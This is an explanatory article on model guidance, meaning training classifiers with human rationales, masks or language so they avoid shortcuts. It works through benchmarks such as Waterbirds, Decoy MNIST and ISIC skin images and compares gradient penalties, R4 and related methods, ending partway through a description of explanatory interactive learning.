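# Guiding what a model attends to during training with human explanations and language

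## What is a shortcut, and what does it mean to guide a model's attention?

Model guidance is a family of training methods in which people specify which parts of an input a classifier should rely on, mainly to keep it from using shortcuts. It is also called explanation-guided learning or machine learning from explanations. An ordinary image classifier learns from photographs and labels. Model guidance adds a *rationale*, a statement of which part of the photograph justifies the label. To provide one, a person may outline the object, draw a box around it, answer yes or no after seeing what the model currently relies on, or write a phrase such as "a photo of a bird" that a second model turns into a map of the image. For text, annotators highlight words.

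### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the intended task and can fail elsewhere. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to random guessing when the shapes' positions changed, because it had learned to use location, while a person would have used shape.

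Sorting by location works for every training picture, but so does sorting by shape, and so does counting white pixels, because the moons are smaller than the stars. Held-out pictures from the same source can't distinguish the three rules, since all of them work there too. Only a test set that differs systematically from the training data can expose the shortcut. People expect the model to use a particular rule, but that expectation appears nowhere in the data. The architecture also matters. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it treats all positions in an image alike.

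A well-documented real case comes from chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on radiographs from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The network reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two systems, but 0.815 on images from a third system, in Indiana. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Much of the 0.931 had little to do with lungs. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai radiographs and 1.2% of the NIH ones, and ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861.

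The more convincing evidence comes from an experiment in which Zech and colleagues resampled the training data. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network scored 0.739 on the hospitals it was trained on and 0.732 in Indiana, so the gap nearly disappeared. When they set the rates at 9.9% for Mount Sinai and 0.1% for NIH, without changing the overall rate, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. The network relied more on the hospital when it was a better predictor of pneumonia.

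The researchers did not show that the pneumonia network used the metal token that radiology technicians place in the corner of the image, though retellings of this story usually include it. The heat maps that highlight the token come from a separate network, which the researchers trained to identify the hospital. The token was also hardly necessary for identifying the hospital, since on average about 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to do so with at least 95% certainty.

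### Waterbirds

Nobody knows exactly which cues hospital data contain. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset in which the shortcut is known because they put it there. They cut birds out of photographs from a standard collection and pasted each one onto a water background (ocean or lake) or a land background (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird (such as a gull, pelican or mallard) or a landbird. In training, 95% of each class appears on its matching background.

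*On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) uses this dataset, called Waterbirds-95%. It also uses a harder variant generated for the paper, Waterbirds-100%, in which no training image breaks the correlation.

| Images | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, 95% variant | 3,498 | 184 | 56 | 1,057 |
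| Training, 100% variant | 3,694 | 0 | 0 | 1,101 |
| Test, both variants | 2,255 | 2,255 | 642 | 642 |

A classifier that ignores the bird and labels an image "waterbird" whenever it detects water gets 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%) right in the 95% variant. The test set splits each class evenly between the two backgrounds, so the same rule scores exactly 50% there, misclassifying every waterbird on land and every landbird on water.

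An average can hide this, and the usual measure is therefore *worst-group accuracy*: accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background the model handles worst, usually waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, and got 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group. (Their average gives each group its share of the training data, which flatters a model that relies on the background.)

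Worst-group accuracy also depends heavily on training settings. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, the same ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 95.7% and a worst-group accuracy of 21.3%. After a single pass through the data, the figures were 93.8% and 6.7%. The unguided ResNet50 of Petryk and colleagues, trained with other settings, reached 73.07% in the worst group. Because an unguided baseline on this dataset can range from about 7% to 73%, a method's gain is meaningful only when compared with a baseline that the same researchers trained and tuned with equal care.

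### When the labels fit both rules

The 95% variant has a remedy that needs no rationales. The 240 images that break the correlation are evidence against the background rule, and training can make them count for more. Sagawa and colleagues did so with group distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of the average loss of model θ on group g

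This raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9% under standard settings, and to 86.0% with early stopping. The method requires someone to record the background of every training image.

This remedy cannot work in the 100% variant, because two of the four groups contain no images to reweight. Lee, Payani and Chau (2024), in *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations*, describe this as a general difficulty for methods that reweight or subsample the training data. One can still give more weight to waterbirds, the smaller class, but that does not separate bird from background. When Petryk and colleagues tried it, worst-group accuracy went from 34.31% to 34.82%, well within the run-to-run variation of about seven points.

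On every training image of the 100% variant, classifying by bird and classifying by background both give the correct label. Any loss that compares only predictions with labels must therefore score the two rules equally, and collecting more such images would not change this. Which rule the network learns depends on its architecture, its pretraining and how easy each cue is to learn.

Petryk and colleagues kept the training images and labels unchanged but relabeled the validation and test images by background instead of bird. An ordinary ResNet50 then scored an average of 86.75% across the four groups, compared with 69.83% when the correct answer was the bird. The same training set can therefore teach a model to classify either birds or backgrounds, and an unguided network learns to classify backgrounds better.

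Even the 100% variant leaks a little outside information. Its validation set is balanced like the test set, and the researchers reused training settings they had tuned on the 95% variant's balanced validation set. Someone whose data all had the perfect correlation would have no balanced validation set to use.

A rationale adds information missing from the labels by identifying the bird, rather than the water, as what matters, even if no image shows one without the other. To use a rationale in training, one needs a way to measure what the model currently relies on.

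### Attribution maps

An attribution map gives each part of the input a score for its contribution to the model's output. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) put several kinds into one notation in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, and the table uses a simplified version of it. S(x) is the model's score for the class in question, and xᵢ is one input value, such as a pixel. The integrated-gradients formula is from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, and the last row is from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), *Grad-CAM*.

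| Map | Formula | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | ∂S/∂xᵢ | How fast the score changes when pixel i changes very slightly. |
| Input times gradient | xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ | The same sensitivity, multiplied by how strong the pixel is. |
| Integrated gradients | (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα | The average sensitivity on the way from a blank baseline image x′ to the real one, times the distance pixel i travels. |
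| Grad-CAM | ReLU(Σₖ wₖAᵏ), where wₖ is the average of ∂S/∂Aᵏ over all positions | Where in the image the late-layer features that raise the class score are active. |

These maps can differ for the same model. Ancona and colleagues consider a model that forecasts capital from two investments as 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The second investment's gradient is nearly ten times as large as the first's. But if someone has put 1,000 into the first and 10 into the second, input times gradient gives 1,050 for the first and 100 for the second, which reverses the order. Both results are correct, because the gradient measures the effect of a small change in each investment, while input times gradient measures each investment's share of the total.

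The plain gradient can also miss a cue. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1. Integrated gradients give 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole change. In general their scores add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. In model guidance, a penalty on the gradient at x = 2 would be zero, so it would not discourage the model from using the cue.

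In Grad-CAM's formula, Aᵏ is the k-th feature map of a late convolutional layer, a small grid that shows where in the image a learned feature is active. The ReLU keeps only evidence in favour of the class. The resulting map is coarse. In the ResNet50 version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, the grid is 7 by 7 for a 224 by 224 pixel image, so each cell covers a 32 by 32 pixel square. This resolution is enough to separate a large bird from a lake, but not much use for separating a beak from the water just behind it.

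Gradient-based maps may also be unstable. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) cites work in which these maps gave opposite scores to inputs that a person could not tell apart.

Papers on guidance often call these maps the model's "attention". This is confusing because transformers have components also called attention, whose weights set how much each part of the input draws on every other part. In most of this literature, attention to a region means only that the attribution map has high values there. Petryk and colleagues, for example, guide a ResNet50 classifier, which has no transformer attention.

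### The general objective

With a map and a rationale in hand, guidance becomes one more term in the training loss. In the form that Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, take from an earlier survey, and with the symbols renamed, it reads:

minimise: L_class(f(X), Y) + λ · L_guide(A(f, X, Y), E)

The first term is the ordinary classification loss of model f on inputs X with labels Y. The second is the *guidance loss*, which compares the attribution map A with the rationale E. For instance, it may penalise large input gradients wherever a mask marks the image as irrelevant. The map must be differentiable because training requires computing how each of the model's weights affects it. On Waterbirds-100%, the two rules still have the same classification loss, but a classifier that relies on water has high attribution values there, which increase its guidance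 loss.

The weight λ sets how strongly the guidance loss penalizes the model. Its value is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the map; Petryk and colleagues used 10,000 for the Waterbirds data. Mask conventions also differ. Ghitu and colleagues use 1 for irrelevant and 0 for relevant, while Petryk and colleagues use 1 for relevant and subtract their map from 1 before applying the penalty. Some methods drop the guidance loss and instead use the rationale to alter the training images, for example by blanking out everything except the object.

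### Plausibility and fidelity

The guidance loss acts on the map, which is only a measurement of the model. Two properties of the map are easy to confuse. *Plausibility* is how well it agrees with a human rationale, and *fidelity*, or faithfulness, is how well it reflects what the output depends on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that confusing the two is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's real reasoning. The worst case may be an explanation that is convincing but false.

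If a Waterbirds classifier relies on the background, a map that highlights the lake is faithful but implausible. The guidance loss instead rewards a map that highlights the bird, which is plausible but unfaithful to this classifier. Training can lower the loss by changing what the model relies on, as intended, or by changing the map while the model keeps using much of the old cue. The two cases cannot be distinguished by the loss value alone. In controlled tests, Dembinsky and colleagues found that the objectives that most improved plausibility were not those that most improved behaviour.

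Human ratings cannot establish an explanation's fidelity to the model because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people rate how plausible the explanation is. Fidelity has to be tested on the model itself. A common test erases the parts of the image that the map scores highest and checks whether the output changes. However, Sundararajan and colleagues note that the model's score may drop merely because the network was not trained on images with holes in them. High fidelity also doesn't show that the model behaves well, since a map that correctly reveals a shortcut is faithful too. To find out whether the model has stopped using the shortcut, we have to check its answers on images where the shortcut fails, such as the 642 waterbirds on land.

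## How does penalising an explanation change what a model learns?

The simplest guidance loss pushes the input gradient, the most basic attribution map, towards zero wherever a person has marked the input as irrelevant. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) introduced this loss for neural networks, and most later papers either try to fix it or use it as a baseline.

### The loss, term by term

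The training objective has three parts:

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ Σₙ Σᵢ (Mₙᵢ · ∂(Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)/∂xₙᵢ)² + β Σⱼ θⱼ²

Here n runs over images, k over classes, i over pixels and j over the network's weights. The first term is the ordinary classification loss, which is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability. The middle term is the guidance loss. Its mask M is 1 at irrelevant pixels and 0 elsewhere, so only the gradients at irrelevant pixels count. An image without annotations gets a mask of zeros and adds nothing to this term. The last term is weight decay, a general penalty on large weights.

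Ross and colleagues considered making the gradients large at relevant pixels instead. They decided against it because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be. A good classifier may well have small gradients at every pixel when the input is far from the decision boundary.

They also differentiated log probabilities, summed over the classes, because this worked best in practice. The two-class case suggests why. Let p be the probability of one class, s the score it is computed from, and x the input. The gradient of p is p(1 − p)·∂s/∂x, which approaches zero as the model becomes confident, so a confident model could use a shortcut with almost no penalty. The gradient of log p + log(1 − p) is (1 − 2p)·∂s/∂x, which approaches the score's gradient in size as p nears 0 or 1.

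Training uses the gradient of every loss term with respect to the weights. The guidance loss already contains a gradient with respect to the pixels, so training has to take the gradient of a gradient. The computer runs the image forward through the network to get the probabilities, then backward to get the gradient at each pixel. It squares the gradients at the masked pixels and adds them up. Then it differentiates that whole calculation, including the backward pass, with respect to the weights. Standard software does this automatically, but the extra pass slows training. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, found that training with this penalty on a set of skin images took 2.3 times as long as ordinary training.

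λ is hard to choose because validation accuracy is a poor guide when the validation data contain the same shortcut as the training data. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the classification loss and the guidance loss are roughly equal, which in most of their experiments meant λ = 1,000. A value ten times too large or too small made little difference. With a far larger λ, the guidance loss outweighed the classification loss so heavily that the model did no better than guessing.

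### A two-feature example

Suppose each input consists of two numbers, a core feature x₁ and a shortcut x₂. The core feature is either 1 or −1 and equals the target. The shortcut equals 3·x₁ throughout the training data. A linear model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which equals (w₁ + 3w₂)·x₁ on these data, so any weights with w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 fit perfectly.

Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from zero, changes w₂ three times as fast as w₁ because x₂ is three times as large. It stops at w = (0.1, 0.3), which is also the perfect fit with the smallest norm. For the training input (1, 3), the core feature contributes 0.1 to the output and the shortcut 0.9. In a conflict case, (1, −3), where the shortcut points the wrong way, the model outputs 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 instead of the correct answer, 1.

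Suppose a person marks x₂ as irrelevant. The gradient of the output with respect to x₂ is simply w₂, so the objective becomes

(w₁ + 3w₂ − 1)² + λw₂²

Both terms are zero only at w = (1, 0), for any positive λ. The model now outputs 1 in the conflict case. Differentiating the penalty with respect to w₂ gives 2λw₂, which is the simplest form of a gradient of a gradient.

Weight decay makes the size of λ matter, because it favours the small weights (0.1, 0.3). Among the perfect fits, the one that minimises β(w₁² + w₂²) + λw₂² gives an output of (λ − 8β)/(λ + 10β) on the conflict case, so the sign is correct only if λ is more than 8β.

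The pull towards the larger feature also appears outside this toy example. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each. One input gave the label exactly. Another, the shortcut, was ten times as large but agreed with the label only 90% of the time. The rest were noise. The classifier got every training example right, but scored below 40% on test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. It had used the shortcut for most of the training examples and the noise inputs to memorise the exceptions. They prove that the smallest-norm solution behaves this way when the shortcut is large enough and the exceptions are few.

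Puli and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no masks. Their loss pushes every example to the same margin, or distance on the correct side of the boundary. This works because the exceptions have smaller margins than the rest. The two-feature example has no exceptions, and (0.1, 0.3) already gives every training case a margin of 1. Equalising the margins would change nothing there, so the mask has to supply the missing information.

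A mask shrinks the set of candidate models. In the example, the perfect fits form a line, and requiring w₂ = 0 leaves one point on it. Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, prove that a smaller set of candidates can reduce the number of labels a learner needs. If the mask is wrong, however, the constraint may exclude the best classifier. They also show that a constraint met on the annotated inputs holds on average for new inputs from the same source, up to some slack. One part of the slack is √(ln(4/δ)/2k) for k annotated inputs and a failure probability δ. With δ at 5%, that part is about 0.15 for 100 annotated inputs and 0.05 for 1,000. The other part depends on how flexible the model is.

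### The first experiments

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on small images of 5 by 5 coloured pixels that two rules could classify equally well. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. An ordinary network learned the corner rule every time. When the researchers penalised reliance on the corners, the network learned the top-row rule instead. This took about 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the data, though 50 were enough when every training batch included them. At intermediate settings, the network mixed the two rules.

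Their better-known test is Decoy MNIST, which adds a grey 4 by 4 patch to a corner of each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The patch's shade encodes the digit in the training images (255 − 25 times the digit) but is random in the test images. An unguided network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. The same architecture reached 96% on ordinary MNIST, and masking the patches raised the Decoy MNIST test accuracy to that level.

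These results show that the penalty can change which rule a network uses. The networks were small, though, with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units, and the masks covered the shortcut exactly.

### A shortcut with almost no gradient

A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so a gradient measured at the training points describes the whole model. A neural network can bend. Add a third unit to the two-feature model:

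w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + v·tanh(5x₂)

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and is flat at both ends. To about twelve decimal places, the new unit outputs 1 at x₂ = 3 and −1 at x₂ = −3, so it encodes the label perfectly using only the shortcut. Yet its gradient at x₂ = ±3 is only about 2 × 10⁻¹². The guidance loss squares this gradient, so the penalty is about 10⁻²¹ even with λ = 1,000.

The penalty still drives w₂ to zero, but it has almost no effect on v. Of the fits that remain, the smallest has w₁ = v = 0.5, and it outputs 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 on the conflict case (1, −3). Half of the model's answer still comes from the shortcut. A model with v = 1 and w₁ = 0 would have almost the same loss and get every conflict case wrong. Annotating more points wouldn't help, because the gradient is just as small at the conflict cases.

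Ross and colleagues acknowledged that input gradients can be zero far from the decision boundary. Sundararajan and colleagues used the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which has the same kind of flat region, to show that the gradient can be zero for a cue the model uses. In a ReLU network, the class score is made up of linear pieces. The penalty can flatten the piece containing a training image without changing the piece next to it.

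Heo and colleagues saw this happen in a small network trained on points in a plane, where they penalised the gradient along the irrelevant vertical axis. The decision boundary ran almost vertically near each training point but curved in between, so the prediction still depended on height. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary. They also proved that, for a class of smooth random functions, the output can change with the irrelevant input even when the gradient is zero at every training point, and that only greater smoothness limits this change.

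Weight decay can produce that smoothness, but it also flattens the response to relevant inputs. The gradient itself may also be unstable. Ghitu and colleagues define its fragility as the amount by which it can change when the input moves within a small region. Their upper bound on fragility for the masked pixels of Decoy MNIST was about 497 for an unguided network and 4.4 after training with the original penalty. The penalty thus helps with fragility even though it doesn't directly target it, but a good deal remains.

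### Limiting changes in the output

One reply is to drop the gradient and test the model's output directly. If the shortcut is irrelevant, altering it shouldn't change the answer. Heo and colleagues add the following term to the classification loss, using a mask that is again 1 for irrelevant inputs:

α · max over |ε| ≤ κ of ℓ(f(x + ε⊙m), y)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, so the change ε affects only masked inputs, and κ limits the size of ε. The term is the model's classification loss ℓ under the worst permitted change. In the linear example with κ = 3, the worst change moves x₂ from 3 to 0, which lowers the output of the model with weights (0.1, 0.3) from 1 to 0.1. The output of the model with weights (1, 0) stays the same.

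For most networks, finding the worst change exactly is too hard, so the paper tries three approximations. The easiest adds random noise to the masked pixels and averages the loss. A stronger one, borrowed from research on adversarial attacks, searches for a bad change in seven small steps, each in the direction that raises the loss. The third, interval bound propagation, gives every masked pixel a range of values and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain the output. Training then improves the worst output in that range.

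Adding random noise to irrelevant inputs during training fails when there are many of them. Heo and colleagues show this with a linear model in which D irrelevant inputs all equal the target and one relevant input equals the target plus noise of variance 1/K. Training with the added noise gives the relevant input a weight of K/(K + D). With K = 10, that weight is 0.91 if there is one irrelevant input and 0.1 if there are 90. The added noise averages out across many copies of the same shortcut, so the model can keep using them.

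To make Decoy MNIST harder, the researchers placed a coloured block beside each digit, so that the shortcut filled half the image, and randomly swapped the two sides. Worst-group accuracy, with each digit as a group, was 10.5% for the unguided network, 46.2% with the original gradient penalty, 51.4% with the search-based method and 47.6% with the interval method. Adding the gradient penalty to either of the last two methods raised this to at least 95%.

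The gradients may explain why the combination works so well. With the original penalty, the model had become insensitive to nearly everything, and its gradient on the block was still about a quarter as large as its gradient on the digit. The interval method reduced that ratio to 0.05, but the gradient on the block remained large in absolute terms. A better attribution map doesn't necessarily provide a better training signal. Replacing the input gradient with integrated gradients, which do register a saturated unit like the tanh above, gave a worst-group accuracy of only 17.6%.

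A harder test used skin images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), where the task is to tell cancerous lesions from harmless ones. About half of the images of harmless lesions show a coloured patch next to the lesion, and none of the images of cancerous lesions do, so a patch reliably indicates that the lesion is harmless.

| Training method | Harmless, no patch | Harmless, with patch | Cancer |
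|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 55.9% | 96.5% | 79.6% |
| Gradient penalty | 67.1% | 99.0% | 63.2% |
| Search for the worst change | 65.4% | 99.0% | 71.7% |
| Interval bounds | 68.4% | 98.5% | 67.7% |
| Search plus gradient penalty | 69.6% | 98.8% | 70.4% |

All the guided models did better on harmless lesions without a patch and worse on cancers. With the gradient penalty, accuracy on cancers fell by 16 points, although results for that group varied widely between runs. Worst-group accuracy still rose because the weakest group improved, but a dermatologist might not consider the change progress.

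Heo and colleagues also tested for the shortcut more directly, by taking harmless images that contained a patch and filling the patch with its average colour. Accuracy on these images fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for the search-based model and from 98.5% to 81.6% for the interval model. With the gradient penalty added, the interval model scored 82.5% on the altered images. The spread between runs was large (17 points for the search-based model), but a model that ignored the patch should lose much less accuracy than this.

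### Penalising the largest gradient nearby

The other reply keeps the gradient but measures it in more places. Ghitu and colleagues call their method R4, for "robustly right for the right reasons". Where the original loss penalises the masked gradient at the training image, R4 penalises the largest masked gradient anywhere in a region around it:

λ · max over ‖ξ‖ ≤ ε of ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m⊙ξ)‖

If the masked gradient is at most δ throughout the region, then moving the masked pixels by a distance r within that region can change the output by at most δ·r. This bound is tighter than the paper's and doesn't need the paper's assumption that a small gradient implies a small second derivative, which isn't true in general.

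The tanh unit shows how much the size of the region matters. The table gives the unit's steepest gradient and the largest change in its output when x₂ moves away from 3 by at most the distance shown.

| Distance allowed | Steepest gradient of tanh(5x₂) | Largest change in output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000000000002 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.00000004 | 0.000000004 |
| 2 | 0.0009 | 0.00009 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |

At a distance of 1, R4 and a limit on changes in the output would both miss this shortcut almost as completely as the original penalty does, but at a distance of 3 both detect it clearly. The region has to reach the point where the model's response changes, and nobody knows in advance where that is. The region can in principle be large, because only irrelevant pixels change.

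Finding the largest gradient in the region is again too hard to do exactly. R4 comes in three versions:

- The **sampled** version tries a number of random changes to the masked pixels and keeps the worst. It is easy to run on large networks, but it will usually miss the true maximum.
- The **adversarial** version searches step by step for a point where the gradient is very different. It can get stuck and so also tends to underestimate. In the tanh example, a search that started exactly at x₂ = 3 might never leave, because ordinary computer arithmetic rounds the slope there to zero.
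- The **certified** version applies interval bounds to the backward pass as well as the forward one, which gives a range that must contain every possible gradient. For x₂ between 0 and 6, the slope of tanh(5x₂) lies between 0 and 5, so the upper bound is 5.

Interval bounds never underestimate the range of possible values, but they may overestimate it badly. If x lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0, because it treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated. These errors build up across layers. The certificate also covers only the masked pixels, within the chosen distance of a given image, so it guarantees nothing about unmasked shortcuts.

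The published general objective penalises the size of the gradient, but the formulas for the sampled and certified versions measure how far the gradient moves from its value at the training image. A linear model's gradient is the same for every input, so those formulas, read literally, would assign no penalty to w = (0.1, 0.3). They would need the original penalty alongside them.

### Benchmark results

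Ghitu and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent on five of them.

| Training method | Decoy MNIST | Decoy DERM | ISIC | Plant | Decoy IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 22.4 | 48.4 | 51.7 | 52.5 | 0.1 |
| Original penalty | 85.4 | 68.3 | 63.0 | 64.8 | 64.7 |
| Interval output bounds plus original penalty | 88.1 | 70.1 | 70.9 | 76.0 | not run |
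| R4, sampled | 88.9 | 69.5 | 78.2 | 66.5 | 74.0 |
| R4, adversarial | 89.5 | 70.5 | 66.7 | 79.2 | 83.0 |
| R4, certified | 94.7 | 78.1 | 71.5 | 82.3 | not run |

Decoy DERM adds coloured patches to skin images. In the Plant data, models tend to rely on the material behind a leaf instead of the leaf. Decoy IMDB puts the word "spielberg" before every positive film review in the training set and "jonah" before every negative one. At test time one of the two words appears at random, and the unguided model got almost nothing right in its worst group.

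The certified version has the highest score on three of the five. On Decoy MNIST, it makes roughly a third as many errors on the worst digit as the original penalty. The gradients suggest that it suppresses the shortcut selectively. The bound on fragility is 0.9 for the patch and 39 for the rest of the image, compared with 4.4 and 7.7 under the original penalty.

On the ISIC images, though, the sampled version scored highest at 78.2%, compared with 71.5% for the certified version and 70.9% for the older combination. The certified score varied by about nine points between runs, and the paper treats the two R4 versions as statistically indistinguishable. The original penalty lowered average accuracy on ISIC from 82.0% to 72.5%, apparently by making the model insensitive to the lesion as well as the patch. The sampled version was unstable on the Plant data, where it scored 66.5% with a standard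 deviation of 29 points.

The researchers used the language model BERT for Decoy IMDB and the image network ResNet-18 for Salient ImageNet, a set of photographs with marked object and background regions. They did not run the certified version on either dataset. For Salient ImageNet, they used a score of up to 100 that compares how much the model's performance drops when noise is added to the object with how much it drops when noise is added to the irrelevant region. The adversarial version raised this score from 48.5 to 68.5 with no loss of accuracy, while the original penalty raised it to 51.6.

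The certified version is also sensitive to architecture. Its best Decoy MNIST result came from a network with a single hidden layer, and its accuracy dropped quickly when the researchers changed the number of layers. They suggest that it would need retuning after such a change. For a larger network, the adversarial version looks more practical.

### Missing and corrupted masks

Since masks cost money, Ghitu and colleagues tested the methods with fewer of them. On Decoy MNIST, the certified version of R4 kept its worst-group accuracy at every share of masks above zero. The original penalty and the interval method of Heo and colleagues deteriorated quickly, and the other two versions of R4 fell in between. The paper concludes that R4 can work with masks on only 20% of the training examples.

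As the researchers removed masks, they also reduced weight decay in proportion, because when they had left it at its tuned value, the share of masks made hardly any difference to the methods that used weight decay. On Decoy MNIST, changing the weight decay mattered much more.

The unguided network, which scored 22.4%, had neither masks nor weight decay, so some unknown part of the rise to 85.4% may come from weight decay rather than the masks. Weight decay hurts in the two-feature example, where the shortcut needs smaller weights. In Decoy MNIST it may help, because telling ten digits apart by a single shade of grey requires a steep, irregular response, which weight decay discourages. The certified version's 94.7% is clearer evidence that masks help, since that model used no weight decay and its accuracy collapsed only when it had no masks at all.

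Wrong masks can do more harm than missing ones. In tests of several kinds of mask corruption, enlarging the masks did the most damage, because an enlarged mask covers relevant pixels and teaches the model to ignore them. Misplaced masks also hurt, especially where the masks were large, but shrinking a mask had little effect. An annotator in doubt should probably draw the irrelevant region too small, and a few careful masks may help more than many sloppy ones.

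### Does ruling out wrong reasons teach the right ones?

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, object to this whole family of losses. They argue that penalising a model for relying on the wrong reasons needn't lead it to the right ones. They add that attribution maps are unreliable and that the gradients of the two losses may pull the weights in opposite directions and stall training.

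Opposing gradients are weak evidence against a penalty by themselves. In the two-feature example, the labels initially push w₂ up while the penalty pushes it down, and training still ends at (1, 0). Any penalty that changes what the model learns will oppose the main loss somewhere. In a deep network, though, the result could be a poor compromise between the two.

The main objection is stronger. If the linear model has another shortcut, x₃ = 3·x₁, and only x₂ is masked, the smallest perfect fit is w = (0.1, 0, 0.3). When both shortcuts point the wrong way, this fit outputs −0.8 because the model now relies on the unmasked x₃. With no mask, the smallest perfect fit is (1, 3, 3)/19, which outputs about −0.89, so the mask hardly helps. Ghitu and colleagues concede this limitation and argue that the remedy is to find all the shortcuts and mask them accurately.

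But the same loss can also specify the right reason if the mask covers everything else. Masking both x₂ and x₃ leaves only x₁. When Ross and colleagues masked every pixel except the corners in their coloured squares, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 training images, whereas without masks it needed almost 10,000. Masking only the corners, which ruled out the easier rule, lowered accuracy until the training set was fairly large. So the objection applies much less to masks that leave only the evidence uncovered than to masks that list known mistakes.

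Tao and Shokri propose a different training procedure, which alternates ordinary training on the labels with a second step. In that step, the network processes a copy of the image that shows only the relevant region, and an added layer learns to make the features of the full image resemble those of the copy. They compared this procedure with Ross and colleagues' penalty using drawings of foxes and cats, drawings of triangles, and photographs of two similar bird species. In some runs, they trained on images with added coloured or plain squares that gave away the label, then tested on images without the squares. The table shows average test accuracy.

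| Training data | Labels only | Gradient penalty | Two-step training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 foxes and cats, no shortcut | 83.7% | 81.5% | 90.3% |
| 1,000 foxes and cats, with shortcut | 60.1% | 60.5% | 72.8% |
| 100 triangles, no shortcut | 68.7% | 64.3% | 87.4% |
| 100 triangles, with shortcut | 60.6% | 57.5% | 78.4% |
| 60 birds, no shortcut | 68.4% | 74.9% | 86.0% |
| 60 birds, with shortcut | 69.8% | 73.3% | 87.8% |

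The penalty did not help against the shortcut in the fox and cat data, which is evidence against using it. The bird data can't show whether the penalty helps, because the shortcut didn't lower accuracy even for models trained on labels alone.

Several features of the experiment favoured the new method. On the drawings, Tao and Shokri trained the other models with a learning rate of 0.01, but searched several combinations of learning rates for their own and chose a lower one for the ordinary training step. The training sets ranged from 10 to 1,000 images. The rationales were also tiny. The one for a fox was a small square over one corner of its triangular head. If the penalty applied to everything outside that square, it covered most of the head too, much like the enlarged masks that did the most harm in the tests by Ghitu and colleagues. Tao and Shokri set λ to 0.001, far below the usual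 1,000, but they chose it to balance the two losses, as Ross and colleagues advise, so the small value alone doesn't show that the penalty was too weak.

The certified results on Decoy MNIST show that such penalties can work, but they fail under some ordinary conditions. Dembinsky and colleagues likewise found that guided training reduced reliance on a shortcut only for suitable kinds of shortcut. Two-step training doesn't remove the problem either. With 1,000 images of foxes and cats, the added squares still lowered its score by more than 17 points, and Tao and Shokri acknowledge that they cannot make a model use only the right reasons.

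## How do people find a shortcut and tell the model about it?

A mask assumes that someone already knows which part of the input is irrelevant. Explanatory interactive learning is a procedure for finding this out during training, by letting a person inspect and correct the explanations of a model's predictions. Teso and Kersting (2019) introduced it in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, which they had first circulated as *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018). It starts with a few labelled examples and a large pool of unlabelled ones, then repeats these steps:

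1. Train the model on the labelled examples.
2. Pick an example from the pool and compute the model's prediction.
3. Compute an explanation of that prediction, such as an attribution map.
4. Show a person the example, the prediction and the explanation.
5. Add the person's answer to the training data.

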